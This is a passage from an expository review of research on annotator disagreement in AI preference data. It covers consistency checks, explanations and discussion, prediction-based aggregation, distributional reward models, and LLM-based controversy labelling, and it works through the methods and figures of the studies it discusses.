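Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether unstable judgments affect the final labels. For each annotator, they measured how much that person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or harm to children, and divided this by the variation in random sets of their ratings. A ratio well below one means the annotator rates prompts on the same theme similarly.

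Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did. The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote on whether a prompt scored at least halfway up the scale. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority on 18.6 percent of prompts.

The appendix suggests a smaller effect. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the majority on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11 percent, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure seems to add the two comparisons together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7 percent. PluriHarms also deliberately includes many borderline prompts, where a small shift can reverse the majority, so filtering would probably change fewer labels in an ordinary dataset.

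A bigger problem is that the ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their judgments. Someone who rates every prompt about privacy as dangerous will look more consistent than someone who distinguishes an ordinary question about privacy from a request to expose a person's records. Removing the second annotator as noise could discard a careful judge or a more permissive set of values. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting annotators this way would improve a reward model.

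Inconsistent annotators would also be hard to screen out in advance. The researchers found that age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in this ratio, which varied more between harm themes than between people.

### Unstable but serious, stable but not about values

An annotator may judge carefully and still change their answer later. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and labelled what each contributed to the plot. The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The divisions were fairly stable, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73, but the labels were much less so, at 0.17 to 0.29. In two of the myths, the same label often began one step earlier or later than in a previous attempt, a pattern that random labelling wouldn't produce. The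 expert had written the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity with the categories can't explain the changes. The study covers only one reader and an unusual task, but someone weighing two moral considerations might waver in a similar way.

Stable answers can be equally misleading. Ghafouri and colleagues imagine three annotators judging which responses are "helpful". One takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and the third practical. Each could repeat their own answers on a retest, which would suggest firm differences in perspective even if all three would agree once they knew which meaning the developer intended. Psychologists call it measurement non-invariance when the same question measures different things in different people.

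A developer who mistook disagreement caused by unclear instructions for a conflict of values might personalise the model instead of clarifying the instructions. But the two problems can overlap. Whether an assistant should comfort a grieving user or give practical advice may depend on values, and defining "helpful" would settle that question without showing that people agree.

Even stable answers that everyone shares can be wrong. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, distinguish reliability (whether repeating a measurement gives the same result) from validity (whether the result is correct). If annotators all misunderstand a concept in the same way, they will agree with each other and give the same answers when asked again, so repeating the question can't expose the mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about what the criteria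 mean to them, or checking statistically whether groups interpret the same items differently.

People can also be consistent on tasks where values hardly matter. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the first. Labelling habits may also cause stable disagreement without any dispute over values. In an inference dataset labelled by four people and examined in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), one annotator chose "neutral" most often, while another chose "contradiction" most often.

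### What repeats would add to a flag

Repeating questions could still remove many false alarms. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 prompts divided the population, but only 21 percent of the 2–2 votes among four annotators came from those prompts. Suppose the same annotators answer again, and the developer keeps the flag on a 2–2 vote only if all four repeat their first answers. If everyone makes independent mistakes 20 percent of the time, about 8 divided prompts and 4 others remain flagged. Divided prompts now make up 69 percent of those flagged, but 92 of the 100 divided prompts go unflagged.

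The improvement depends on annotators' mistakes being independent each time they are asked. Misreadings and false beliefs can last as long as values do, so many of the disputes they cause would be flagged too.

Repeating every question also doubles the cost of annotation. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a cheaper check that repeats 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5 percent would add $250 to a $5,000 project. That would help a developer find annotators who often contradict themselves. But most prompts would have no repeated answers, so the developer still couldn't tell which split votes were stable.

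## Asking annotators for reasons, discussion and predictions

Repeating a question can show that an annotator's view is stable, but not what it is based on. Some researchers have therefore also asked annotators to explain their labels, discuss them with someone who disagrees, or predict how other people will answer. Explanations and discussions expose many mistakes and misreadings. But most of these experiments used questions about language or facts, so they provide little evidence on whether the remaining disagreements are about values.

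### Explaining a label and checking it later

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, tried to separate annotation error from valid variation by having annotators judge their own reasoning. They used 500 items from the inference task described earlier. The procedure had two rounds:

1. Four annotators chose one or more labels for each item and explained each choice in a sentence. They wrote 1,933 explanations in all.
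2. At least a month later, the same four people saw every label and explanation for each item, without names, and judged whether the explanation made sense for the label.

A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it approved their own explanation for it. The annotators had given 878 different labels across the 500 items, and 129 of these (14.7 percent) were errors. Removing them lowered the average number of labels per item only from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the variation remained.

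One text said that the price of a newspaper preprint "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents". Annotators judged whether it followed that preprints can cost as much as $5. One said it did, one said it was a contradiction, and two chose neither. In the second round, the two who had not chosen "neither" rejected their own explanations, which left "neither" as the only valid label. But two other annotators accepted the explanation for "contradiction" that its writer had rejected. If Weber-Genzel and colleagues had relied on peers' judgments, the item would still have had two valid labels.

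An annotator's rejection of their own earlier explanation doesn't prove that the label was a mistake. The annotators had just read other people's explanations, which may have swayed them, and answering "I don't know" counted as not approving. The check can also miss a misunderstanding that the annotator still has, as can repeating a question.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the data and found that rejections depended heavily on the annotator and hardly at all on the item. Annotators whose tendency to reject was one standard deviation above average had 3.3 times the usual odds of rejecting their own label, compared with 1.05 times for items one standard deviation above average. These figures are rough because there were only four annotators, but they suggest that the self-check mostly measures how critical people are of their own work,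 which is a problem for a flag that has to classify prompts.

Chew and colleagues also found that some pairs of annotators consistently approved each other's explanations more than other pairs did. They take this as a sign that annotators hold different but coherent interpretations. They caution that experts and novices could produce the same pattern, as could people who share a mental shortcut.

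### Finding the errors automatically

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether software could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. The table shows how many of each method's top 100 labels were errors.

| Method | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| GPT-3.5, shown the explanations | 21 |
| Best method based on how a small model learns each label | 24 |
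| Fewest votes from 100 crowd workers | 35 |
| Fewest votes from the four annotators | 42 |
| GPT-4, shown the explanations | 46 |
| Fewest approvals from the other annotators | 47 |

GPT-4 nearly matched the annotators' peers in the top 100 but did worse over the whole ranking, where its average precision was 31 percent and theirs was 47 percent. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones may well do better.

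The vote counts matter more for a flag. Of the 100 labels ranked most suspicious because few of the four annotators had chosen them, 42 were errors, but at least one person still considered each of the other 58 valid. A developer who discarded them would therefore lose more valid labels than errors, even on a task that has little to do with values.

Later work casts doubt on whether all 129 labels were errors. Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, trained small language models on the annotators' labels and tested how well the models predicted the votes of 100 crowd workers on other items. Removing the labels that annotators had disowned made the predictions worse, increasing the average gap between predicted and actual votes (measured by KL divergence) from 0.17 to 0.25. Some of the disowned labels may reflect readings that other people share. But removing labels also leaves fewer per item,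 which may have made the predictions too one-sided, and the crowd workers made mistakes too.

Zuo and colleagues also tried to do without human explanations. They had four open-weight language models write reasons for every possible label and then score those reasons. The best result was 31 errors in the top 100. GPT-4's figure isn't directly comparable, because GPT-4 judged the annotators' own explanations.

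### Disputes that outlast clearer instructions

A simpler approach is to clarify the instructions and see which disagreements remain. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies a disagreement as noise if correcting mistakes or clarifying the task can generally resolve it, and as signal if annotators have to draw on their personal beliefs and experiences. These definitions leave out factual disputes that persist because some annotators have false beliefs.

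*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) takes a similar approach. The researchers used about 50 pilot examples to find gaps in their guidelines, revised the guidelines, and then had five people label each item. All five gave different labels on only about 1 percent of items. The researchers argue that unclear guidelines would have produced far more of these cases, so the remaining disagreements must be meaningful.

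That doesn't follow. An ambiguous rule usually has two or three plausible readings, so five people would split 3–2, not five ways. Even if all five guessed at random among five labels, they would all choose different labels only 3.8 percent of the time.

Annotators' own accounts suggest that many lasting disagreements are about interpretation. The annotators of *ToxiREX* set aside errors and compatible answers, then attributed most of the remaining disagreements to subjectivity, which usually meant they had understood a comment differently. At most 9 percent of disagreements fell outside these three categories, typically because one annotator fundamentally rejected another's interpretation.

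### Discussing disputed labels

Discussion could distinguish disputes over facts from disputes over values if only the factual ones end once people compare evidence. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) tested a related idea in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, with 316 crowd workers and two tasks. In the objective task, workers used an official definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. In the subjective task, they decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic.

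Workers first labelled the texts alone. The researchers then put the workers in groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. Each group discussed the text in two rounds of online chat. Each member then privately chose a final label or called the dispute irresolvable. A dispute counted as resolved only if everyone chose the same label. Some groups lost a member, so the analysis covers 206 groups that began with a 2–1 split and 102 that began with a 1–1 split.

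The paper reports a statistical model of what predicted whether disputes were resolved, but not the share resolved in each task. The table gives the model's results as odds.

| Comparison | Odds of resolving the dispute |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the group called the case subjective, compared with nobody | 0.12 times |
| Everyone blamed a fuzzy definition, compared with nobody | 0.23 times |
| Everyone blamed contradictory evidence, compared with nobody | 0.23 times |
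| Members wrote equal amounts, compared with one member writing nearly everything | 0.23 times |
| The group began 2–1, compared with 1–1 | 0.51 times |
| Sarcasm task, compared with the objective task | 1.8 times (not statistically significant) |

Disputes about sarcasm were, if anything, easier to resolve, although Schaekermann and colleagues had expected them to be harder. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that discussion settles objective questions but not subjective ones. It also doesn't test disputes over values, because people who disagree about sarcasm are mostly disagreeing about what a reviewer meant.

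Groups that called a case subjective rarely resolved it, which makes that reason look more promising as a flag. But workers gave their reasons when they submitted their final labels, so some may have called a case subjective because they had just failed to agree about it. They had also listed likely causes of disagreement before the discussion, but the model didn't use those answers.

On 25 sentences with known answers, workers became more accurate after discussion. Smaller groups who only reconsidered their labels, or saw others' votes without talking to them, showed no clear improvement, so the arguments themselves seem to have helped. Workers said that others had pointed out details they had missed or assumptions they had made.

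### Persuasion and pressure

People may also agree because they feel outnumbered or want to finish. Schaekermann and colleagues checked for this in 136 groups that began with a 2–1 split. About half adopted the majority's label, and the rest either adopted the minority's label or stayed divided. The researchers conclude that their method discouraged people from simply following the majority.

The test can't establish that, because it counts unresolved disputes as evidence against pressure. The result would be the same if half the groups had followed the majority and the other half had never agreed, even though no minority would have persuaded anyone. The researchers also offered each worker 50 cents for every case the whole group answered correctly, which may have added to the pressure by giving a lone dissenter a reason to vote with the others.

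Experts can all agree after discussing a case without making it clear why. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three sleep technologists assign 1,920 half-minute recordings to stages of sleep. The technologists disagreed on 29 percent of the recordings, then discussed 30 of the disputed ones in person. They reached a unanimous decision on all 30, although they were free to call a case irresolvable.

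Some of these disputes had simple causes, such as different display settings. But one expert's original labels matched the group's decisions no better than chance, with a kappa of 0.02, while the other two had kappas of 0.50 and 0.63. That expert may have been wrong more often or may have given in more easily. Unanimity also doesn't mean that each recording had one correct stage, because sleep changes gradually and some recordings contained more than one stage. The experts may sometimes have settled on a convention.

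### Matching the remedy to the problem

Discussion is unlikely to help much if everyone lacks the same information, so Chen and Zhang (2023) measured ambiguity and disagreement separately in *Judgment Sieve*. Annotators marked the range of ratings they would accept instead of choosing one rating. The average width of the ranges measures ambiguity. Disagreement is the overlap expected between randomly placed ranges minus the actual overlap.

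Suppose two annotators use a scale from 0 to 1. If one accepts 0.1 to 0.3 and the other accepts 0.7 to 0.9, ambiguity is 0.2. The expected overlap for ranges this wide is 20 percent, but these don't overlap at all, so disagreement is also 0.2. If both annotators are unsure and accept anything from 0.1 to 0.9, ambiguity rises to 0.8. Their ranges overlap completely, compared with an expected 80 percent, so disagreement falls to −0.2.

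Chen and Zhang tested the method on 50 pairs of words, which people rated for relatedness, and 50 Wikipedia comments, which they rated for toxicity. To reduce ambiguity, they added an example sentence for each word, or the earlier comment that the writer was answering. To reduce disagreement, they had separate workers discuss disputed items in small groups and write guidelines, which new annotators then followed. The table shows the change for the 10% of items that scored highest on each measure.

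| Task | Ambiguity after adding context | Disagreement after adding guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Word relatedness | −21.4% | −22.2% |
| Toxicity | −25.7% | −11.2% |

Each of these groups has only five items, with about five annotators per item. Chen and Zhang also picked the items for their extreme scores, so part of the drop was probably due to chance, as in the Estonian study. But a chance drop would have occurred with either remedy, and only the remedy aimed at each problem produced a statistically significant drop, so the two measures seem to capture different problems.

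When the researchers simulated applying the remedies only to the worst tenth of items on each measure, average ambiguity and disagreement across all items fell, but not significantly. Adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2.1 percent for word pairs and 3.5 percent for comments. Chen and Zhang suggest that once people understood a comment better, their differences over what counts as toxic became more visible.

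Guidelines can also hide a difference in values, just as a fixed definition of "helpful" could. One group proposed the rule "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." New annotators who follow that rule will agree more often, even if some think a call to deport an ethnic group is toxic.

### Resolution as a test for contested questions

Discussion could still remove many of the false alarms among flagged prompts. In the earlier example with four annotators, 176 of 1,000 prompts received a 2–2 vote, but the population was divided on only 38 of them. Suppose discussion resolved 90 percent of the disputes that came from mistakes and 30 percent of those that came from real divisions. About 26 divided prompts and 14 others would remain flagged, raising the divided share from 21 percent to about two-thirds. The 90 and 30 percent rates are invented, and none of these experiments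 measured such rates on value-laden questions.

The mistakes in this example are random slips, which are probably the easiest to correct. Discussion is much less likely to settle a dispute over whether vaccines cause autism if some annotators distrust the scientific sources that others cite. That dispute would stay flagged even though it has a correct answer, while a dispute about abortion could lose its flag because one annotator got tired of arguing. A developer who used resolution as the test would then treat the vaccine question as contested and the abortion question as factual.

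### Answers that are more popular than predicted

Asking people to predict other people's answers avoids group pressure, because they don't have to talk to each other. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use these predictions to find the correct answers to questions that most people get wrong. They choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

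In the earlier example, 60 percent of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, although it isn't. Suppose people start out thinking it equally likely that Philadelphia is or isn't the capital, and know that 90 percent would say yes if it were and 60 percent would if it weren't. Each person then treats their own answer as evidence. For someone who says yes, the probability that Philadelphia is the capital becomes 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent, so they should predict that 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60, or 78 percent, of people will say yes.

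| Answer | Share of people | Their estimate that Philadelphia is the capital | Their prediction of the "yes" vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 60% | 78% |
| No | 40% | 20% | 66% |

On average, people predict that 73 percent will say yes and 27 percent no. But 40 percent say no, so "no", the correct answer, is surprisingly popular. The method works here because people who know the real capital also expect most others to get the question wrong.

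Prelec and colleagues prove that if people reason in this ideal way, the rule finds the answer best supported by the available evidence. They tested it on 490 factual questions of the same kinds that McCoy and Prelec used. It made 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote overall, and 48 percent fewer on state capitals. They acknowledge that the rule can fail if the available evidence is incomplete or misleading.

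The method assumes that each question has a correct answer, but it selects an answer even when there isn't one. McCoy and Prelec describe a study in which researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". About half agreed, and they predicted that 61 percent of others would too. Students who refused predicted that 30 percent would agree. The average prediction was therefore about 46 percent, so "yes" was slightly more popular than predicted. The method would select "yes", although neither answer is correct.

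The pattern of predictions doesn't separate facts from values either. Suppose 60 percent of people think eating meat is acceptable and 40 percent think it is wrong, and the two sides make the same predictions as in the Philadelphia table. The method would choose "wrong", but the result would show only that opposition to eating meat is more common than people think. The method would also choose a false answer if 20 percent of annotators believed that vaccines cause autism and people predicted that only 12 percent did.

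In the study of art prices, participants also said whether they liked each work, and they predicted other people's answers to both questions. This made it possible to compare facts and tastes directly, but McCoy and Prelec analysed the prices and not the tastes.

Predictions might still reveal whether annotators realise that a question is divisive. Before the discussions about sarcasm and places, Schaekermann and colleagues asked workers to predict how many people would agree with their label. Workers distinguished divisive texts from the rest with 61 percent accuracy on the objective task, the one about places, where guessing would give 50 percent, but they did no better than chance on the sarcasm task.

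## Reward models trained to predict disagreement

Extra votes, repeat answers and discussions cost money on every prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates that each annotated preference pair cost $0.10 to $0.70. Its annotators, fewer than 20 people, together completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. At those rates, 20 votes on each of 40,000 pairs would cost $80,000 to $560,000 and take at least five years. Zhang and colleagues argue that training a reward model to predict disagreement is cheaper. Such a model learns from a few votes on each of many pairs, and can then flag likely disagreement on prompts nobody has voted on.

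The best of these models detect disagreement better than chance but not reliably, and they don't identify its cause. A language model that reads the prompt can label the question as factual or subjective, which isn't possible from annotators' votes alone. But researchers have barely tested how accurate those labels are on controversial questions.

### What a single score hides

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which predicts the vote using only the gap between the two responses' scores. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula can express disagreement only as a smaller gap. When annotators split evenly, the best-fitting gap is zero, whether they are comparing two almost identical bean recipes or two opposing essays on the death penalty.

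In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trace this problem to hidden context, meaning anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't given to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students.

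Suppose 80 percent of users have high incomes and value an answer at 0 if it covers the grants and 1 if it doesn't. The other 20 percent value the same answers at 10 and 0. Covering the grants is worth 2 points on average and leaving them out is worth 0.8, but 80 percent of users prefer the answer that leaves them out. A Bradley–Terry model would give that answer a reward about 1.4 higher, just as it would if everyone preferred it and a fifth of them chose the other answer by mistake.

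### Giving each response a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one score. In the mean-and-variance version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that A beats B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

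Suppose response A argues for abolishing the death penalty and response B summarises both sides. Both have a mean score of 3 on a five-point scale, but the standard deviation is 2 for A and 0.5 for B. Compared with each other, each wins half the time. Against a poor response, C, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, B wins 99.8 percent of the time but A wins only 83 percent, because some people dislike A intensely. Giving each response a single score could not fit these results, because A and B would need equal scores to tie and should then beat C equally often.

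Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so the model has to learn about spread from similar responses to other prompts. Fang and colleagues prove that choices between pairs can't determine the means and spreads uniquely. Multiplying every mean and every σ by ten leaves all the predicted votes the same. Because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, this is also true if you multiply the means and σs for just one prompt. So you can't tell from the votes whether opinion is more spread out on one prompt than on another, which is the comparison a flag depends on. The model's tendency to treat similar texts alike may keep the scales roughly comparable, but this isn't guaranteed.

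Fang and colleagues set the scale by adding two labels to each response: whether its quality passes a low threshold, and whether it passes a high one. With thresholds of 2 and 4, 69 percent of people would place response A above the low threshold and 31 percent would place it above the high one. For response B, the figures would be 98 and 2 percent. Only one mean and one spread fit each pair of percentages. In the experiments, however, the labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. Such labels can set a common scale, but they add no direct evidence of how much people differ.

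A wide range of scores also has many possible causes. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on Anthropic's preference data, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. When they trained a mean-and-variance model on both sets of choices without labeling which was which, they attributed 47 percent of the variation in scores to hidden context. The figure was 11 percent for the helpfulness data alone and 23 percent for the harmlessness data alone. The method can therefore detect that a dataset mixes two standards. But the hidden context in this test came from different instructions, and the researchers' definition of hidden context also includes random mistakes.

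A developer could use the range without flagging anything, by scoring each response near the bottom of its range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. One of their models scored the harmful answer higher 32 percent of the time using average scores, and 13 percent using the bottom of the range. This rule favours caution, so a response that most people love but a few consider harmful may score lower than one that nobody minds.

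### Two peaks instead of one

A bell curve has only one peak, so it represents two opposed camps as one broad group centred on a view that perhaps nobody holds. The model with the 13 percent result avoids this by predicting a separate probability for each of several possible scores.

In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) let the distribution of scores take any shape. Their model turns random noise into a score step by step, and repeats this to build the distribution. They report that the distributions have more peaks when human annotators disagree more.

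Training can also produce two peaks when annotators aren't split into opposing camps. When Wang and colleagues train on preference pairs, they set a target score of +0.5 for the chosen response and −0.5 for the rejected one. If annotators choose at random between near-identical recipes, similar recipes will have a target of +0.5 half the time and −0.5 otherwise. The model could then learn two peaks for a question on which nobody has a strong view.

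Knowing who gave each label could help separate contested questions from factual ones. But *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that distributional models average over annotators, so they can't use the fact that the same people keep taking the same side.

### How well the models detect disagreement

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could identify the diverging pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They measured success with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly drawn diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly drawn agreed pair. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

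The researchers treated a small gap between an ordinary reward model's two scores as a sign of disagreement. For mean-and-variance models, they looked for both a small gap between the means and wide spreads.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 70B, single score | 0.40 | – |
| Skywork 27B, single score | 0.49 | – |
| Bradley–Terry, trained on majority labels | 0.46 | 0.48 |
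| Bradley–Terry, trained on every label | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, as first proposed | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, revised by Zhang and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Probability of each rating from 1 to 5 | – | 0.65 |

The single-score models did no better than guessing, even after training on every label. One likely reason is that a small gap between two responses' scores indicates shared indifference rather than division. On HelpSteer2, the average gap from a single-score model trained to predict ratings was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called a tie. It was 1.22 on diverging pairs, and 1.34 when annotators on both sides had strong preferences.

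The revised mean-and-variance model distinguishes slight preferences from strong ones and accounts for annotators judging similar responses alike. It also identified the preferred response about as accurately as the Bradley–Terry models, which the original version did not. Each test used only 500 pairs, so differences of a few hundredths in AUROC could be due to chance.

A model that separated divided prompts from the rest with an AUROC of 0.65 would be a weak way to flag them. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, 100 of which divide the population, a 2–2 vote among four annotators flagged 176 prompts, 38 of them divided. If the model's scores followed bell curves, its top 176 prompts would include about 32 divided ones. That is slightly worse than four votes, but the model needs no votes on the prompts it scores.

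These models could be better than their scores suggest, because the test labels also come from only a few votes. In the same example, if any dissent among four annotators counts as disagreement, a model that perfectly identified the prompts that divide the population would have an AUROC of only about 0.55, since most of the dissent comes from mistakes. But a model can also score well by learning which lengths and formats annotators disagree about, since length and format were among the most common causes of disagreement in both datasets.

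### The most divisive prompts in WildBench

Zhang and colleagues also used their best detector to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests in which a language model grades the responses. For each prompt, they took responses from five leading models, multiplied each response's predicted probability of a 1 rating by its predicted probability of a 5, and averaged the products. A response whose predicted ratings are split evenly between 1 and 5 scores 0.25, the maximum, while one predicted to receive only 3s scores zero.

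The researchers then read the 50 highest-scoring prompts. In 21 of them (42 percent), some models complied with the request and others refused. Another eight (16 percent) were unclear requests. Disputes over whether to comply made up only 4 percent of the diverging pairs in HelpSteer2, the dataset whose ratings were used to train the detector. The detector's highest scores therefore seem to go disproportionately to prompts that some models refuse, although WildBench's prompts may also produce more refusals. Zhang and colleagues did not read a random set of prompts for comparison.

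The score depends on the responses as well as the prompt. If all five models gave the same careful summary of the abortion debate, annotators might rate every response highly and the prompt would not be flagged. A prompt could also score highly because the models have different refusal policies, even if the public agrees on the question.

### Labelling questions before anyone votes

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used language models to classify each first-stage preference pair before annotation. The models labelled each pair as objective or subjective and rated its controversy as low, medium or high. They labelled about 75 percent of the pairs objective, and rated 74 percent low in controversy, 20 percent medium and 6 percent high.

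Labelling subjectivity and controversy separately has an advantage over counting votes, because it can distinguish three kinds of question that can all produce the same split vote. An accurate labeller would mark the vaccine question as objective and controversial, the question about Bumiputera privileges as subjective and controversial, and the bean recipe as subjective but uncontroversial.

To check the labels, people reviewed 500 pairs and accepted 90.6 percent of the controversy labels and 87.4 percent of the objectivity labels. The controversy rate is little evidence that the "high" controversy labels, which matter most, are accurate. Only 6 percent of pairs had that label, so the overall rate could reach 90.6 percent even if every one of those labels were wrong. The reviewers also saw each label before judging it, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

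The team also reports that people working without AI tools had an "agreement rate" of 81 percent on objective pairs and 76 percent on subjective ones. This rate measures how often they matched the labels that people had originally given under the team's full procedure, which allowed search engines and AI assistants. It doesn't measure how often two independent annotators agree, so the small gap is not evidence that subjective questions divide people only slightly more than objective ones.

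The procedure also made agreement on subjective pairs more likely. Annotators followed a written guideline for each pair instead of their own preferences, and the team discarded pairs if an annotator couldn't decide between the responses. The team also prioritized objective pairs with little controversy. It acknowledges that its approach may not fully capture minority preferences. A developer who used the labels this way would risk discarding contested questions instead of treating them separately.

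### Asking language models to predict the vote

Another approach is to ask a language model what share of annotators would choose each answer. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), Ni, Fan and colleagues tested this approach on five datasets, using models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. They compared the predictions with those of two much smaller models they had trained on thousands of items, each with several human labels. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement, using the best result for each approach.

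| Task | Language models asked directly | Small models trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences (HelpSteer2) | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Hate speech | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Positive emotion | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Negative emotion | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.18 | 0.29 |

Both approaches were weakest or nearly weakest on chatbot preferences, the task closest to a developer's needs. A correlation of 0.23 means the predictions account for about 5 percent of the variation in disagreement. Part of the problem may be that each HelpSteer2 item has only a few votes, which give a rough measure of how divided people are.

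The language models also did poorly on items chosen because people disagreed strongly. On every such item, between a third and half of annotators had chosen the less popular label, so a model that always answered "50 percent" would never be off by more than 17 percentage points. On chatbot preferences, the best language model was off by 18 points on average.

On these divided items, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers beat comparable chat models in only 9 of 50 comparisons. Asking the chat models to reason step by step improved their predictions, so reasoning itself wasn't the problem. Ni and colleagues read a sample of cases and found that the reasoning-trained models usually reasoned as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way. The tests used DeepSeek-R1 and related models from early 2025, so current models may do better.

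A developer can also train a model to predict the share of people who prefer an answer. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) does this with scoring rules such as the Brier score, which penalises a prediction by its squared distance from the actual label (1 or 0). If 60 percent of people prefer A, a prediction of 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.24, while a prediction of 1 has one of 0.40. The average penalty is lowest when the model predicts the true share. But even a perfect prediction would give no more information than the vote itself.

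A model's inconsistency might be a substitute for human disagreement that costs less to collect. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that several models gave less consistent answers across prompts on texts that divided human coders, though Mistral's answers were more consistent on those texts. Of six text features, only length significantly predicted human disagreement. Longer texts give annotators more to misread or weigh differently, whether or not the texts involve values.

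### Recognising a controversial question

Language models may identify a question as contested when they answer it but not when they judge other answers to it. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions without a consensus answer, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recordings. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The models often chose an option such as "debatable" when it was available, but called far fewer ties when they compared two short arguments for opposite answers.

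This difference matters because developers use AI judges to replace human votes. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when a language model judged MultiPref pairs. It chose a winner on 74 percent of the pairs on which people diverged and 73 percent of those on which they agreed. So a flag based on ties between AI judges would miss most of the disputes that appear in human votes.

Asking a model directly whether a question is debatable looks more promising, but the test can't measure how well this separates contested questions from factual ones. Every question in the collection supposedly lacked a consensus answer, so a model that called everything debatable would get a perfect score. GPT-4o also tended to choose a side when the researchers didn't offer a neutral option, so the result depends on how the developer asks.

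The collection mixes values with facts. It includes "Are there parallel universes?" and "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?", and the researchers acknowledge that people may disagree about whether the second belongs there. They chose some of the other questions because no answer received more than 70 percent of human votes. A model trained on such a list would label disputed facts as contested questions, as vote-based flags do.

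### Training on every label

A developer could also keep the disagreement in the training data instead of using flags. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate 1,761 responses to prompts related to gender, with about three people per response. They then used five versions of the ratings to train seven language models to be less toxic.

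| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than training on the majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal. But training on the average rating worked almost as well, and an average combines each response's ratings into one number that doesn't show who disagreed. So the benefit may come mostly from preserving how strongly people judged each response. For example, if three people rate a response 1, 1 and 5, the majority vote is 1, while the average rounds to 2.

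The full-agreement version probably did poorly simply because it had too little training data. People disagreed about roughly 85 percent of the responses, so keeping only the unanimous ones would have left about 260 for training. This is a practical reason to avoid filters that keep only unanimous items, but it doesn't show that the discarded disagreements were about values.

Lower toxicity is also an odd measure of whether a model respects different views. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses, and its scores agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time. Yet men in the study had rated responses as 18 percent less toxic than women had. The experiment therefore judged the models by a single standard of toxicity, although its participants disagreed about what that standard should be.

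## Disputed facts, shared values and rules for contested questions

Using disagreement to flag contested questions would work best if people agreed about facts and disagreed only about values. Opinion polls can test whether they do, because for many poll questions we already know whether evidence has supplied an answer. In the United States, large minorities reject or doubt well-established findings, while nearly everyone agrees on some moral judgments.

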